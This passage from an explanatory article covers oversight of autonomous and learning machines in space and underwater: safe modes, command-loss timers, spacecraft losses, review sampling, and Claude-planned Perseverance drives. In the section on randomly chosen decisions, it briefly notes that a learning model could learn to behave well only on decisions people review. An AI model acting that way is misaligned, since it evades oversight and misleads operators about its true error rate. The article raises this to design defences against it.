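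An automatic rollback could not have done this. In MCUboot's usual arrangement, software runs from one fixed location, so a dead chip there would stop every stored version from running. A machine on a long mission needs spare memory and a way to start a checkpoint from a different location. It also needs a basic program that can send the memory contents to Earth when everything else has failed.

### When going back does harm

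An old version may no longer suit the vehicle. If a fin bent on day 4, the copy saved on day −1 has never steered with the damage. The vehicle could store its fin correction separately and apply it to the old model, but nobody has tested that combination, so it needs its own trial. The supervisor can also run the old model in shadow mode on recent data before the switch, which may show that the "bad" version still performs better.

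The surroundings may also have changed. If unfamiliar terrain caused the failure, the restored model will meet the same terrain, learn from it and fail again, and the machine could spend the whole period out of contact switching between versions. The supervisor should therefore count rollbacks, store the count outside the checkpoints and switch off learning when the count reaches a limit. Even without learning, a spacecraft can switch repeatedly between computers for reasons unrelated to its software version. NASA's *MRO Spaceflight Computer Side Swap Anomalies* traces the orbiter's unexpected computer swaps to a known limitation in a chip.

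Rollback can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. In some of its modes, MCUboot erases a version that failed to confirm itself, so that it never runs again. Before rolling back, a learning machine should save the failed model, the examples it trained on and the inputs from just before the alarm. Curiosity kept its fault history where engineers could read it without running the failed computer's software. Before engineers erased Spirit's flash memory, they planned to have the rover send its most important data to Earth (Spaceflight Now's *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble*).

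Restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the machine has already done. A satellite can restore last week's cloud filter, but it cannot recover the clear pictures that the faulty filter deleted. If an underwater vehicle has used its energy reserve, a rollback will not restore that energy or bring the vehicle closer to home. The supervisor should recalculate the remaining energy and the route home before the old model takes over. The telemetry should list every action the bad version took, so that people know which measurements to distrust or repeat.

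## What the machine does when a fault occurs or contact fails

When a wheel jams or a radio fails, restoring an earlier version does not help, so the machine has to enter its safe state. On a deep-space probe, this is usually a safe mode. In *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, Pell, Sawyer and colleagues describe safe modes that need very little hardware and can keep a spacecraft healthy for days or weeks.

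### Where each machine can wait

| Machine | Safe state | What keeps it there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Point the solar panels at the Sun and listen | Wheels or thrusters | Pointing control has to keep working |
| Rover | Stop driving and turn off the instruments | Its own weight | Cold can still drain the battery |
| Underwater vehicle in open water | Drop a weight and float up | Buoyancy | It drifts, and the dive is over |
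| Underwater vehicle under ice | Retrace its route, then surface | Nothing, until it reaches open water | It needs power, steering and navigation all the way |

Stopping is simplest for a rover, although a robot that stops inside a nuclear building may be stranded there. A spacecraft has to keep controlling its orientation, which can use up propellant. NASA's Mars Odyssey orbiter needs three working reaction wheels to point itself, but one of its four failed in 2013 and another stopped in November 2026. Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026) reports that without the wheels, the remaining propellant would keep the orbiter pointed for only one to two months.

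A floating vehicle needs no power to stay at the surface, but in a current of 0.5 km/h it drifts 36 km in 72 hours. It must therefore save enough charge to keep reporting its position.

Under an ice shelf, where operators have lost vehicles, there may be nowhere to wait. Retracing the outward route is usually safer than taking a short cut, because the vehicle has already found that way clear. But it can still drift off the route. If its position error grows by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it could be a kilometre off course after going 100 km in and 100 km back. Designers also need a simpler fallback in case navigation fails, such as holding a compass heading towards open water while the collision checks keep running.

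### What a safe state must provide

NASA's *Fault Protection* requires a spacecraft's safe state to protect the hardware and provide an uplink and a downlink, with exceptions for certain failures. For an adaptive system, designers can check five conditions:

- Power: the machine collects as much energy as it uses, or its battery will outlast the longest wait for help.
- Heat: every part stays within its temperature limits, including parts that the instruments normally keep warm.
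- Position: no current, slope or orbit will carry the machine into danger while it waits.
- Contact: it can receive commands even if its main antenna points the wrong way, and preferably report its condition.
- Independence: it uses no output from the learned model and no setting that the model can change.

These conditions can conflict. For example, turning the panels towards the Sun may turn the main antenna away from Earth. Pell and colleagues describe the usual solution, an antenna that receives commands at a low data rate from almost any direction.

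### The command-loss timer

When no commands arrive, a machine cannot easily determine whether its receiver has failed or nobody is sending. Many spacecraft settle the question with a clock, which *Command-loss timer* compares to a software watchdog. A typical design could work like this:

1. Every valid command resets the timer to its full length.
2. The timer counts down between commands and keeps its count through restarts.
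3. If it reaches zero, the software treats the receiver as faulty.
4. The machine enters its safe state, switches to a backup receiver or antenna, and listens through at least one scheduled contact.
5. If it still receives nothing, it tries the next combination.
6. A valid command ends the search and resets the timer.

Any valid command can reset this timer, because any command proves that the receiver works. Permission to keep learning therefore needs a separate timer.

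The timer has to be longer than any ordinary silence but short enough to leave time for recovery:

longest planned gap + ordinary delays < timer < survival time − recovery time

Survival time here runs from the last command. Suppose an underwater vehicle in open water surfaces for commands every 72 hours, and bad weather can delay a contact by a day. The timer must be longer than 96 hours. At its last contact, the vehicle has enough charge for 192 hours of travel. It needs 36 hours' worth to reach its recovery point and the equivalent of another 48 to keep transmitting there. This leaves 108 hours, so any setting between 96 and 108 hours would work. If the vehicle had only 168 hours of charge, the upper limit would fall to 84 hours and no setting would work. Operators would then have to arrange earlier contacts or bring the vehicle closer to home.

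A spacecraft's recovery time depends on how many combinations of equipment it has to try. With two receivers, two antennas and one contact a day, a full search takes four days. Contacts can also be further apart. Cassini's designers planned for one eight-hour contact a week during most of its mission to Saturn. A command sent at the end of one contact would be 160 hours old at the start of the next, and 328 hours old if the spacecraft missed that one. Operators should also lengthen the timer before a planned silence, such as a conjunction, and shorten it afterwards.

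Contact is sometimes lost permanently. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* provides for a stored sequence that would keep a probe operating if it could no longer receive commands. An adaptive system in that position could keep using its last approved model, but it should not resume learning, because nobody could ever correct it.

### Voyager 2's scheduled realignment

On 21 July 2023, a planned series of commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe could no longer receive commands or return data, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023). However, its software resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointing at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake.

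The team restored contact sooner. Several ground antennas together detected the probe's carrier signal, which showed that it was still operating. An antenna in Canberra then sent a command for the probe to point back towards Earth. The command and the reply each took 18.5 hours to arrive. The team began receiving data again on 4 August, after a 14-day gap.

Voyager 2 was not an adaptive system, but its scheduled reset would suit one because the reset doesn't require the software to detect a fault. The reset works only if a bad command or update cannot also change its schedule or the reference the machine uses to find Earth.

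Operators can also set any change that might break contact to reverse itself automatically. JPL's *Record Set for Most Distant Spacecraft Maintenance* describes how engineers switched Voyager 1 to backup pointing equipment that nobody had tested since 1980. They first made a temporary switch that reversed itself, then made the final one nine days later.

### How Hitomi's safe mode made its spin worse

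Japan launched the X-ray satellite Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. The Japanese space agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (JAXA, 2016) reconstructs the loss. Hitomi's software used star trackers (cameras that measure orientation from the stars) to keep updating an estimate of the error in the satellite's gyroscopes, although it had no learned model.

After a turn, this estimate normally jumped and then settled as star tracker data came in. This time the data stopped just after the jump, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating and used the reaction wheels to counter this, which made the satellite actually rotate. When the star tracker recovered, the software rejected its correct readings because they differed from the software's estimate of the satellite's orientation by more than one degree.

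The wheels gradually built up momentum, because the magnetic devices that normally remove it did not work properly while the satellite was in the wrong orientation. At the last contact the wheels held 112 units of momentum, close to the limit of 120. When they passed the limit, the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thrusters should have stopped the rotation and turned the panels to the Sun, but they made the satellite spin faster until both solar panels and an instrument boom broke off, about half an hour after the switch. JAXA estimates that the panels would break at about 150 degrees a second, roughly 25,000 times the original rate of rotation.

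Operators had uploaded the wrong thruster settings four weeks earlier. An employee of a support company had entered negative numbers where all the values should have been positive, and nobody ran the simulation that would have checked them. The safe mode switched to backup hardware, but this could not correct the settings. A simple onboard check for negative numbers could have rejected them. NASA guidance recommends designs that detect and block invalid commands caused by human error. Operators should also retest the safe state whenever they change a setting it uses.

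People had some chance to intervene, since telemetry showed the wrong orientation at three contacts, the first almost five hours before the breakup, but no correction took effect in time. The satellite also had a Sun sensor that could have exposed the error, but designers had left it out of the safe-mode trigger. The sensor measured accurately over only 20 degrees, while normal observations could take the satellite up to 30 degrees from the Sun, so including it might have caused unnecessary stops and lost observing time.

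JAXA suggests that a sensor with a wider field of view could have triggered a different safe mode, one that used the wheels and reset the gyroscope estimate. If Hitomi had started facing the Sun, it would have reached a 30-degree limit after about 83 minutes, more than four hours before the thrusters took over.

### Perseverance's two faulty radios

Perseverance communicates with its relay orbiters by UHF radio. While the radio is working, it sends a "heartbeat" signal to the rover's computer about every four seconds. On 30 October 2026 these signals failed to arrive. After 25 missed signals in a row, or about 100 seconds, the software turned off the radio, switched to the backup and put the rover into safe mode. Waiting for many misses prevents one lost signal from stopping the rover.

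Wall (2026), in *Trouble at Mars*, calls this an antenna issue, but Jspace News places the faults in the radios. After the rover left safe mode, engineers found the backup radio transmitting at about half its expected power. They stopped using both radios and communicated with the rover directly from Earth. Posch (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance And Odyssey Teams Investigate Technical Issues*, puts the direct link at 800 bits per second, compared with 2 million through the orbiters. A one-megabyte picture would take nearly three hours to send directly, so the team halted science to leave room for diagnostic data.

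The team hoped to resume science by the end of November. On 7 December, David (2026) reported in *Perseverance Mars Rover* that pictures from the science cameras had begun to reappear, but did not say whether the radio was fixed.

The rover's software does not learn in use, and its automatic response worked as intended. The rover stayed in contact because the direct link does not use either UHF radio. The weak backup shows why operators should test backup equipment regularly, since a fault may go unnoticed until the machine needs the backup.

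### When stopping would lose the vehicle

When a spacecraft enters safe mode, it usually starts by abandoning whatever it is doing. During an orbit insertion, that would probably end the mission, because the spacecraft has to fire its engine at the right time and for long enough for the planet's gravity to capture it.

For Cassini's arrival at Saturn, engineers wrote a command sequence that the spacecraft could restart. If the main engine shut down, the software would switch to the backup engine, begin the sequence again and use stored information to recognise that it was a restart. It would then work out how much more the spacecraft had to change its speed:

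remaining change = required change − change already made + correction for the new position

Suppose the spacecraft has to slow by 600 m/s and the engine fails after 350. The backup has to supply another 250 m/s, plus the correction. If the software lost its record of the first burn, it would slow the spacecraft by another 600 m/s, for a total of 950. The record therefore has to survive a computer restart.

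Designers must decide which fault responses stay active during such a manoeuvre. The software can ignore an overheating camera, but it must respond to a dead engine. It should shut down a working engine only if continuing is more likely than stopping to lose the spacecraft. NASA's guidance gives the example of blocking an engine shutdown when the backup is impaired.

Cassini's solution applied only to that manoeuvre. Pell and colleagues developed a more general system, Remote Agent, which could write a new plan on board. If it could not repair its current plan, it put the spacecraft into a stable standby mode while it made another. In October 1995 it completed a simulated version of Cassini's orbit insertion despite various failures. It planned from models of the spacecraft's equipment and did not learn from experience. Even this kind of planner can stay in standby only while there is still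 time to finish the burn.

### Whether to keep learning

An adaptive system should stop learning when it enters its safe state. A stationary machine with its instruments off collects unrepresentative data, and training uses power the machine may need. Engineers can also diagnose a model more easily if it isn't changing. The machine can keep recording data, but operators should decide when learning resumes.

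Learning should also stop before a manoeuvre that the machine cannot interrupt, preferably at the last contact, so that operators know which version will run. The drawback is that the machine cannot learn to compensate if the vehicle changes partway through, as it may if a thruster weakens. Designers can prepare for likely failures with a conventional controller that makes small corrections within approved limits. A vehicle retracing its route under ice with a bent fin would need similar corrections.

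But freezing the latest values can be dangerous. Hitomi's gyroscope estimate did so much damage because it stopped updating while it was wrong. When learning stops, the software should return to approved values or switch to a controller that doesn't use the learned ones. This advice is an inference from spacecraft without learned models, and flight tests have not yet confirmed it for adaptive systems.

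### How readily the machine should stop

A safe stop is often a minor setback compared with losing the vehicle. Mars Odyssey spent only about 21 hours in safe mode in July 2012, according to JPL's *Orbiter Enters, Then Exits, Standby Safe Mode* (2012). Diagnosis can take longer. When Voyager 1's fault protection apparently shut off a transmitter, NASA expected that finding the cause might take days to weeks.

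Suppose that an alarm has a probability p of signalling a fault that would destroy the vehicle, and that stopping would prevent this. Stopping costs c days out of the T that remain, and has a probability q of losing the vehicle itself. It is worthwhile if

p > c/T + q

When Hitomi began to rotate, about 1,057 days remained of its three-year goal. A risk-free three-day stop would have been worthwhile even if the chance of a fatal fault was only 0.3%. But with the wrong thruster settings, q was close to 1 for the safe mode that used thrusters.

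The case against frequent stops is that false alarms use up mission time. A three-day stop every two weeks would take more than a fifth of it. *Mars-bound spaceship experiencing technical issues* (2020) reports that the spacecraft carrying Perseverance entered safe mode soon after launch in July 2020, probably because a part became slightly colder than expected in Earth's shadow. Futurism's *Blue Screen of Death* quotes a journalist who blamed a temperature limit set "a bit too strictly". That stop did no lasting harm, but a similar one could ruin a rare observation.

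Hitomi's designers explicitly wanted to avoid unnecessary stops. After losing the spacecraft, JAXA concluded that its requirements had covered observing conditions in detail but included little about safety.

Operators may also learn to dismiss frequent stops. Hitomi's star trackers behaved unexpectedly 19 times before the final incident, and the team continued operations without resolving the problem or properly reporting it to the institute's safety staff. This evidence is indirect, because these were sensor problems rather than safe stops, but it shows that a team can get used to unexplained warnings.

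As with drift alarms, designers can make the machine respond in stages. It might first switch off its learned controller, then pause its work, and enter a full safe state only if the problem continues. The telemetry should include the reading and the limit that triggered each stop, so that operators can correct a limit that is too strict.

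## Reviewing behaviour and sending corrections in short contact windows

At each contact, operators have to work out what the machine has been doing and decide what to change, using only the data the link can carry. The SpIRIT satellite had a data allowance of 1 MB a day, so sending all 128 usable pictures, at 6 to 7 MB each, would have taken more than two years. The 27 half-megabyte thumbnails that people labelled for Joukhadar and colleagues amounted to about two weeks of the full allowance.

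### A budget of 1 MB a day

Suppose an adaptive rover has the same 1 MB a day to itself. Like the rover in the earlier example, it has one contact a day and updates its model every ten minutes. It also makes a decision every ten seconds. The contact may end early, so the rover sends the most urgent records first. The sizes in the table are illustrative.

| Order | What the rover sends | Amount | Size |
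|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health | 50 readings every ten minutes, two bytes each | 14 KB |
| 2 | Changes to the model | A fingerprint and eight numbers, such as test scores, for each of 144 versions | 9 KB |
| 3 | Interventions by the safety checker | A total, and details of up to 200 at 100 bytes each | 20 KB |
| 4 | Drift scores | 116 running totals every hour | 11 KB |
| 5 | A list of all decisions | 8,640 entries of eight bytes | 69 KB |
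| 6 | Selected decisions with their inputs | 60 records of 5 KB, each with a small piece of the image | 300 KB |
| 7 | One thumbnail | | 500 KB |

The total is about 924 KB, which leaves 76 KB for resending lost data. The first four rows take 55 KB, so operators would have them even if the link failed after 6% of the transmission. Health comes first because people may need to act on it during the same contact. The model's history comes next because reviewers can't interpret a decision without knowing which version made it.

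A thumbnail is as large as 100 decision records, so the rover should send one only when a record is hard to judge without it. A full model of ten million parameters would take 40 days to send. But if the change envelope allows only 8,000 numbers to vary, their final values for the day take 32 KB and fit into the spare room. Engineers could then run that exact version of the model on Earth.

### Why reviewers need randomly chosen decisions

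The rover can flag decisions for review when its confidence is low, when the safety checker intervenes or when a drift score rises. It won't flag confident mistakes, such as labelling soft grey ground as firm.

Suppose it flags 5% of its 8,640 daily decisions and half of those are wrong, while 10% of the rest are wrong. That makes 216 mistakes among the flagged decisions and 821 among the others. People who reviewed only flagged decisions would never see almost four-fifths of the mistakes. They couldn't estimate the overall error rate either, which requires weighting each group by its size:

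0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 10% = 12%

Operators could divide the 60 records equally between flagged decisions and decisions chosen at random from the rest. At an error rate of 10%, a day's 30 random records have a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 26% for one day and 88% over a week. If reviewers find no mistakes in a day's 30 random records, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

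Successive decisions tend to be alike, so it helps to review one chosen at random from each 48-minute period. A program separate from the learning model should choose these decisions after the rover has acted, or the model could learn to behave well only on decisions that people will review. Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare, dangerous decision, so reviewers still need the flagged records.

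### Reconstructing why a planner acted

A decision can look wrong until reviewers know what led to it. NASA JPL lists three questions for people reviewing an autonomous spacecraft: what state it is in, what happened on board, and why the software made its decisions. In its example, scientists ask for more than 15 hours of magnetic measurements and five observations of any plume (a jet of material from the surface). The spacecraft reaches its limit for stored images, so it takes more magnetic measurements instead of further plume observations. Reviewers who didn't know it had reached that limit might think it had missed the plume.

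When a spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands, engineers usually make one prediction of its telemetry and compare the two. An onboard planner can follow many different paths and still be working properly. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, designed tools for this problem around an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. The method has five main steps:

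1. Before sending a set of goals, engineers specify what could vary, such as how long a task takes or whether a camera resets.
2. They run thousands of simulations with a copy of the onboard planner, and group similar outcomes.
3. After the contact, they find the group that best matches the events the spacecraft reported.
4. They compare the real telemetry with that group's predictions and investigate any differences.
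5. Where readings are missing, software estimates which states and faults would best explain the data that did arrive.

The fifth step can help with a report that the spacecraft has detected nothing. Suppose each flyby of Triton has a 30% chance of passing a visible plume. A working detector finds 90% of plumes, and one with its threshold set too high finds 10%. Engineers initially think there is a 5% chance that the threshold is too high. If false detections never occur and the flybys are independent, one flyby without a detection raises that chance only to 6.5%, but ten in a row raise it to 47%. Engineers could settle the question sooner by checking a few randomly chosen pictures in which the detector found no plume.

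A planner can also make a failing part harder to notice. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that the planner may reschedule tasks around a weak subsystem. If a battery is losing capacity, for example, the planner might schedule less work each day and complete all of it. Reviewers therefore have to check the battery as well as the list of completed tasks. The paper proposes that spacecraft send compact snapshots of the planner's state so engineers can compare the conditions the planner expected with the real ones.

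These tools are for planners that do not learn. For an adaptive planner, the copy on Earth would also need the parameters on board at the time of each decision. Otherwise the simulations might explain the behaviour of a version the spacecraft was no longer using.

### How much reviewers can take in

There is little evidence about how well people do this work. In the 2021 study, Castano and colleagues had six people operate the imaginary spacecraft over three days. Two belonged to the research team, and the other four worked on JPL flight projects. The tools were mock-ups, which a researcher clicked through at the participants' request. The researchers added a camera reset to the scenario, so the spacecraft photographed only the less important of two planned features. The participants had to work out what had happened.

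Participants generally completed their tasks, and Castano and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions". But reviewers can be confident and still be wrong, and the researchers drew their findings from conversations and journals. They didn't measure how many faults participants missed or how tired participants became.

The study suggests that people rely on whatever is easiest to see. One participant acted as "autonomy engineer", a proposed role for someone who understands both the onboard software and ordinary operations, and worked almost entirely from a timeline, warning messages and resource plots. The researchers think more complex plans may also require a diagram of how the tasks depend on one another. In another case, the early forecasts left out an outcome with a 2% chance, in which the spacecraft would observe every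 plume of interest. One scientist said a team could spend a month arguing over which observations to give up before learning that this outcome was possible.

A 2023 JPL poster recommends software that takes over mechanical tasks to reduce operators' mental load. This is a design goal, so operators would still have to check whether reviewers can keep up. At three minutes each, the rover's 60 decision records would take three hours of an eight-hour review. Operators could measure reviewers' attention by adding a few records with known mistakes. If reviewers caught 80% of those mistakes, a measured error rate of 10% would suggest a true rate of about 12.5%.

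### Corrections for a machine that has moved on

By the time a correction arrives, the problem may have changed. Suppose Tuesday's telemetry shows a rover steering three degrees too far right, which would put it about five metres off course after 100 metres. Engineers send a command to steer three degrees further left. When the command arrives on Wednesday, the rover may have already learned to compensate by itself, and the correction would make it steer three degrees too far left.

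To prevent this, the command can carry its own limits:

| Part of the correction | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Steer three degrees further left |
| Condition | The rover still drifts between two and four degrees to the right, measured from pictures of landmarks |
| Expiry | Discard the command 30 hours after the telemetry it answers |
| Reversal | Restore the old setting if the error grows, or if operators do not confirm the change at the next contact |

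The command should arrive 24 hours after the telemetry, and its expiry time allows for a six-hour delay. If the condition isn't met, the rover keeps its old setting and reports the measurement. Fixed software should check the condition, because a faulty model might misjudge it. The reversal also must not depend on the setting that the command changes.

Too many conditions can block a useful correction. If a command runs only when five independent conditions hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding, the command will run only about 77% of the time. With one contact a day, a blocked command delays the fix by at least another day. Some corrections, such as pausing learning or lowering the speed limit, are safe in almost any state. Operators can send one of these first and take longer over the precise repair.

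Contact windows also limit how much people can send. The Viking 1 lander usually accepted commands for about 15 minutes per contact. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that by the early 1980s ground staff entered commands by hand, taking two minutes to load and verify each one. They could load at most 24 at a time, which took 48 minutes. A later recovery plan needed at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, and engineers had to write new software to send them. Operators of an adaptive machine should prepare and test the emergency commands they are likely to need before a contact begins.

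### When commands from Earth ended missions

A correction can do more harm than the fault it is meant to fix. Mistaken commands led to the loss of Viking 1, Phobos 1 and Mars Global Surveyor, none of which had software that learned.

By 1982, Viking 1's batteries were losing capacity. On 19 November, operators sent a new charging sequence, and the lander never contacted Earth again. Mudgway explains that engineers had written the sequence into memory that held the directions for pointing the main antenna. One of the lander's two command receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna. The mistake therefore cut off commands as well as data. Engineers tried for months to correct the pointing, recharge the batteries and restart the computer.

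The lander also had a program that would start transmitting automatically after eight missed contacts. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) describes plans to listen for this signal on 5 May 1983. But the program was designed for a receiver failure, and its signal would have gone out through the same badly pointed antenna. A command that changes battery settings should have permission to write only to the memory reserved for them.

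The Soviet probe Phobos 1 was on its way to Mars when controllers sent it new software on 29 August 1988. It missed its next contact on 2 September. HEASARC's *Phobos 1*, a page from a NASA archive, attributes the loss of contact to a faulty command sequence from Earth. According to an account hosted by UFRGS, a Brazilian university, the upload switched off the thrusters that controlled the probe's orientation, so its solar panels turned away from the Sun and its batteries ran down. Later that month, Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet space research institute, said that hopes of regaining contact were "less than slim" (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988)).

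According to The Space Review, the mistake was a single wrong character, and the onboard software lacked the safeguards to stop it. The two-command rule for functions that could permanently damage a mission might have helped, but only if one faulty upload could not supply both commands.

Mars Global Surveyor was lost after engineers tried to correct a harmless difference. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the probable sequence:

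1. In September 2005, operators updated an antenna setting in the orbiter's two control systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect.
2. A full readout of the memory later revealed the mismatch. In June 2006, operators tried to remove it but sent the new value to the wrong memory address.
3. This disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point during an emergency.
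4. On 2 November, a routine command drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The software concluded that the panel was stuck and entered its emergency mode.
5. In that mode, sunlight overheated one battery. The software mistook the heat for overcharging and stopped charging it.
6. The other battery could not power the spacecraft alone, and both probably ran out within 12 hours. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so operators could not see what was happening.

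The last contact was only 13 minutes long. Telemetry showed many alarms, but none indicated immediate danger, and the engineers began to investigate straight away. Two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal. By then the orbiter had been carrying the bad settings for five months. Another full memory readout after the June command could have revealed them.

The review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the mistake. It said the settings should have been reviewed periodically. On an adaptive machine, operators would also need to test corrections with a current copy of the learned settings, since a command that worked on last month's copy might fail on today's.

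### The Mars drives that Claude planned

Operators can also carefully review commands written by AI before sending them. In December 2025, JPL engineers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. Claude worked on Earth, and people reviewed its plans before sending them to Mars.

Perseverance's human planners normally mark out a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover's navigation software steers around obstacles between them. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that Claude used orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that engineers first gave Claude information from years of rover driving. Claude then built the route from ten-metre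 segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language.

The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. They used the simulation to test whether the commands were compatible with the flight software, predict the rover's positions and look for hazards along the route.

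The engineers also reviewed the route themselves. In one narrow corridor, pictures taken from the ground showed the sand ripples on each side more clearly. Claude had not seen these pictures, and the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, describes the changes as minor. JPL says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which can apply only to the first draft.

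Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours. Because of the signal delay, engineers could not have stopped the rover in time if it had headed into danger, so they had to find any serious mistake before each drive.

Reviewers need information that the planner lacked, because a simulation can check half a million variables and still miss a ripple that is absent from its map. Two successful drives are also little evidence of how often such plans would fail. By the same calculation as for the rover's decision records, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%.

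The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. They could check the whole plan because it did not change between the review and the drive. On a rover whose driving model kept learning, the digital twin would need the model's latest version, and operators would have to pause learning from when the rover sent that version until the drive ended.

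## What space missions with onboard autonomy have shown

Engineers reviewed Claude's routes for Perseverance before any command reached Mars. Since 1999, NASA has also flown software that writes or revises plans on board, where nobody can review each decision first. None of the planners below learned during its mission, so they provide better evidence about overseeing software that acts independently than software that changes itself.

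### Remote Agent and a fault that appeared only in flight

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test new technology, including the Remote Agent software. Remote Agent had completed a simulated arrival at Saturn three years earlier. Pell and colleagues described it before the flight as having three parts. A planner turned goals into a timeline for each component of the spacecraft and kept the timelines consistent. For example, it could schedule a picture only while the spacecraft stayed pointed at the target. An executive broke the plan into commands and started each activity when its conditions were met. A diagnosis program compared commands with sensor readings to work out which components had failed, and suggested repairs.

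Engineers first designed Remote Agent to run without any help. After working with mission operators, they added ways for people to take back some control. Operators could send it broad goals, exact timed commands or a mixture of the two, and could tell it that a sensor was faulty.

Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. The next day it failed to turn off the ion engine as planned, and engineers stopped the experiment. One of two processes running at the same time in the executive had checked whether an event had happened, found that it hadn't, and prepared to wait for a signal. The other process sent the signal after the check but before the wait began, so the first process missed it and kept waiting, and the plan stalled.

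Ground tests had missed the fault because it occurred only when two events happened in the wrong order within a very short time. Two years earlier, researchers had used an automated tool to search another part of the executive for timing faults and had found one of the same kind. A wider search might have found this one too. Remote Agent ran again on 21 May and completed the experiment's remaining goals, including responses to simulated equipment failures.

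The plan itself had been correct. The ordinary flight software could still protect the probe, and operators could turn off Remote Agent from Earth, so the stall did little more than delay the team.

### Four layers of checks on Earth Observing-1

The Autonomous Sciencecraft software ran on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite from 2004 until the satellite retired in 2017. It searched new images for events such as eruptions, floods and breaking ice. When it found one, its planner could schedule a second look on a later orbit in place of a less important observation. Scientists chose which events it looked for and which follow-ups it could request. Some of its classifiers were trained on the ground with labelled images and did not change in orbit.

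The team checked the same hazards at several levels. For example, an instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long:

- operators checked that every command to turn it on had a command to turn it off soon afterwards;
- the planner always scheduled the two commands together;
- the executive timed the instrument and turned it off if it exceeded the limit;
- the satellite's original fault protection did the same.

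The last two checks used the actual time, so they could catch a mistake by the planner or an activity that ran too long. But if engineers had given all four levels the same wrong limit, none would have protected the instrument.

The onboard computer also limited what the software could detect. One of the satellite's instruments recorded about 220 wavelengths of light, but the software could analyse only 12 of them. It could therefore miss events that scientists would find in the full data, and it would never schedule follow-up observations of them.

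### Choosing rocks and steering around them

AEGIS, a program that chooses rocks for Mars rovers to study, outlines the rocks in a picture, measures features such as size and brightness, and ranks the rocks by the scientists' criteria. On Curiosity, it then aims a laser instrument at the top-ranked rock. The scientists decide when it may run and how many measurements it may take, and it does not learn from the results. Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that it picked the desired type of rock about 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% without intelligent targeting.

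The team usually runs AEGIS after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the new location. *Mars Curiosity Blog Sols 4852-4858* (Schwenzer, 2026) describes a planning session in spring 2026 for which the rover's data did not arrive in time. The planners didn't know exactly where Curiosity was, so they scheduled two AEGIS measurements and many observations of the atmosphere, all of which would be useful wherever the rover had stopped.

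NASA gave its Mars rovers this kind of authority gradually. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) traces it back to Spirit and Opportunity, which could pick out pictures of dust devils. Opportunity later chose rocks to photograph further, and Curiosity chose targets for its laser. PIXL then became the first instrument on another planet to make decisions based on its own chemical analysis.

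Perseverance steers between waypoints with software called AutoNav, which photographs the ground as the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map, and ranks about 1,700 possible paths. It then checks the best ones for collisions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Checking the best paths first saves computing time because the rover needs only one that is safe.

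By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 km, more than 90% of it with AutoNav. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) compares that share with about 5% for AutoNav's first version, on Spirit and Opportunity. IEEE Spectrum gives 6.2% for Curiosity. Better hardware explains part of the increase. Perseverance has faster cameras and a separate computer for images, so it doesn't have to stop to plan its next move.

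These percentages measure how much the teams use AutoNav, which is only indirect evidence of safety. Mercer (2026), in *AI for Science*, gives two examples of the software avoiding hazards. In June 2021 it stopped Perseverance before a rock during a "guarded" drive, in which people set the path and the software watches for obstacles. In April 2023 it steered the rover around hazards by itself. Glare is still a problem when the rover is heading towards the Sun, and it has to park by mid-afternoon because its navigation cameras can't see the ground well enough.

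A rover can also get stuck on ground that looks clear. In April 2005 Opportunity spun its wheels in a sand ripple while driving without measuring slip, and engineers needed more than five weeks to free it. Visual odometry can detect slip by comparing successive pictures to measure how far the rover has really moved. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that Perseverance had used it for over 99% of its driving by December 2025. The check doesn't depend on how the rover chose its path, so it would also suit a rover whose driving software learns.

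### How the On Board Planner schedules Perseverance's day

Until October 2023, operators fixed the time of nearly every activity on Perseverance in advance. They couldn't predict exactly how long each would take, so they added generous margins. On Curiosity, which worked the same way, activities on average took 28% less time than planned. Perseverance often stayed awake with nothing to do, which drained its battery because the rover uses more power when awake than its generator supplies.

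On 5 October 2023 the team gave control of the schedule to software called On Board Planner. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists the events that make it revise the schedule:

- a new plan begins;
- the rover wakes up;
- an activity fails, or other software blocks it;
- an activity ends earlier or later than expected by more than a set amount;
- a timer runs out, roughly once an hour while the rover is awake.

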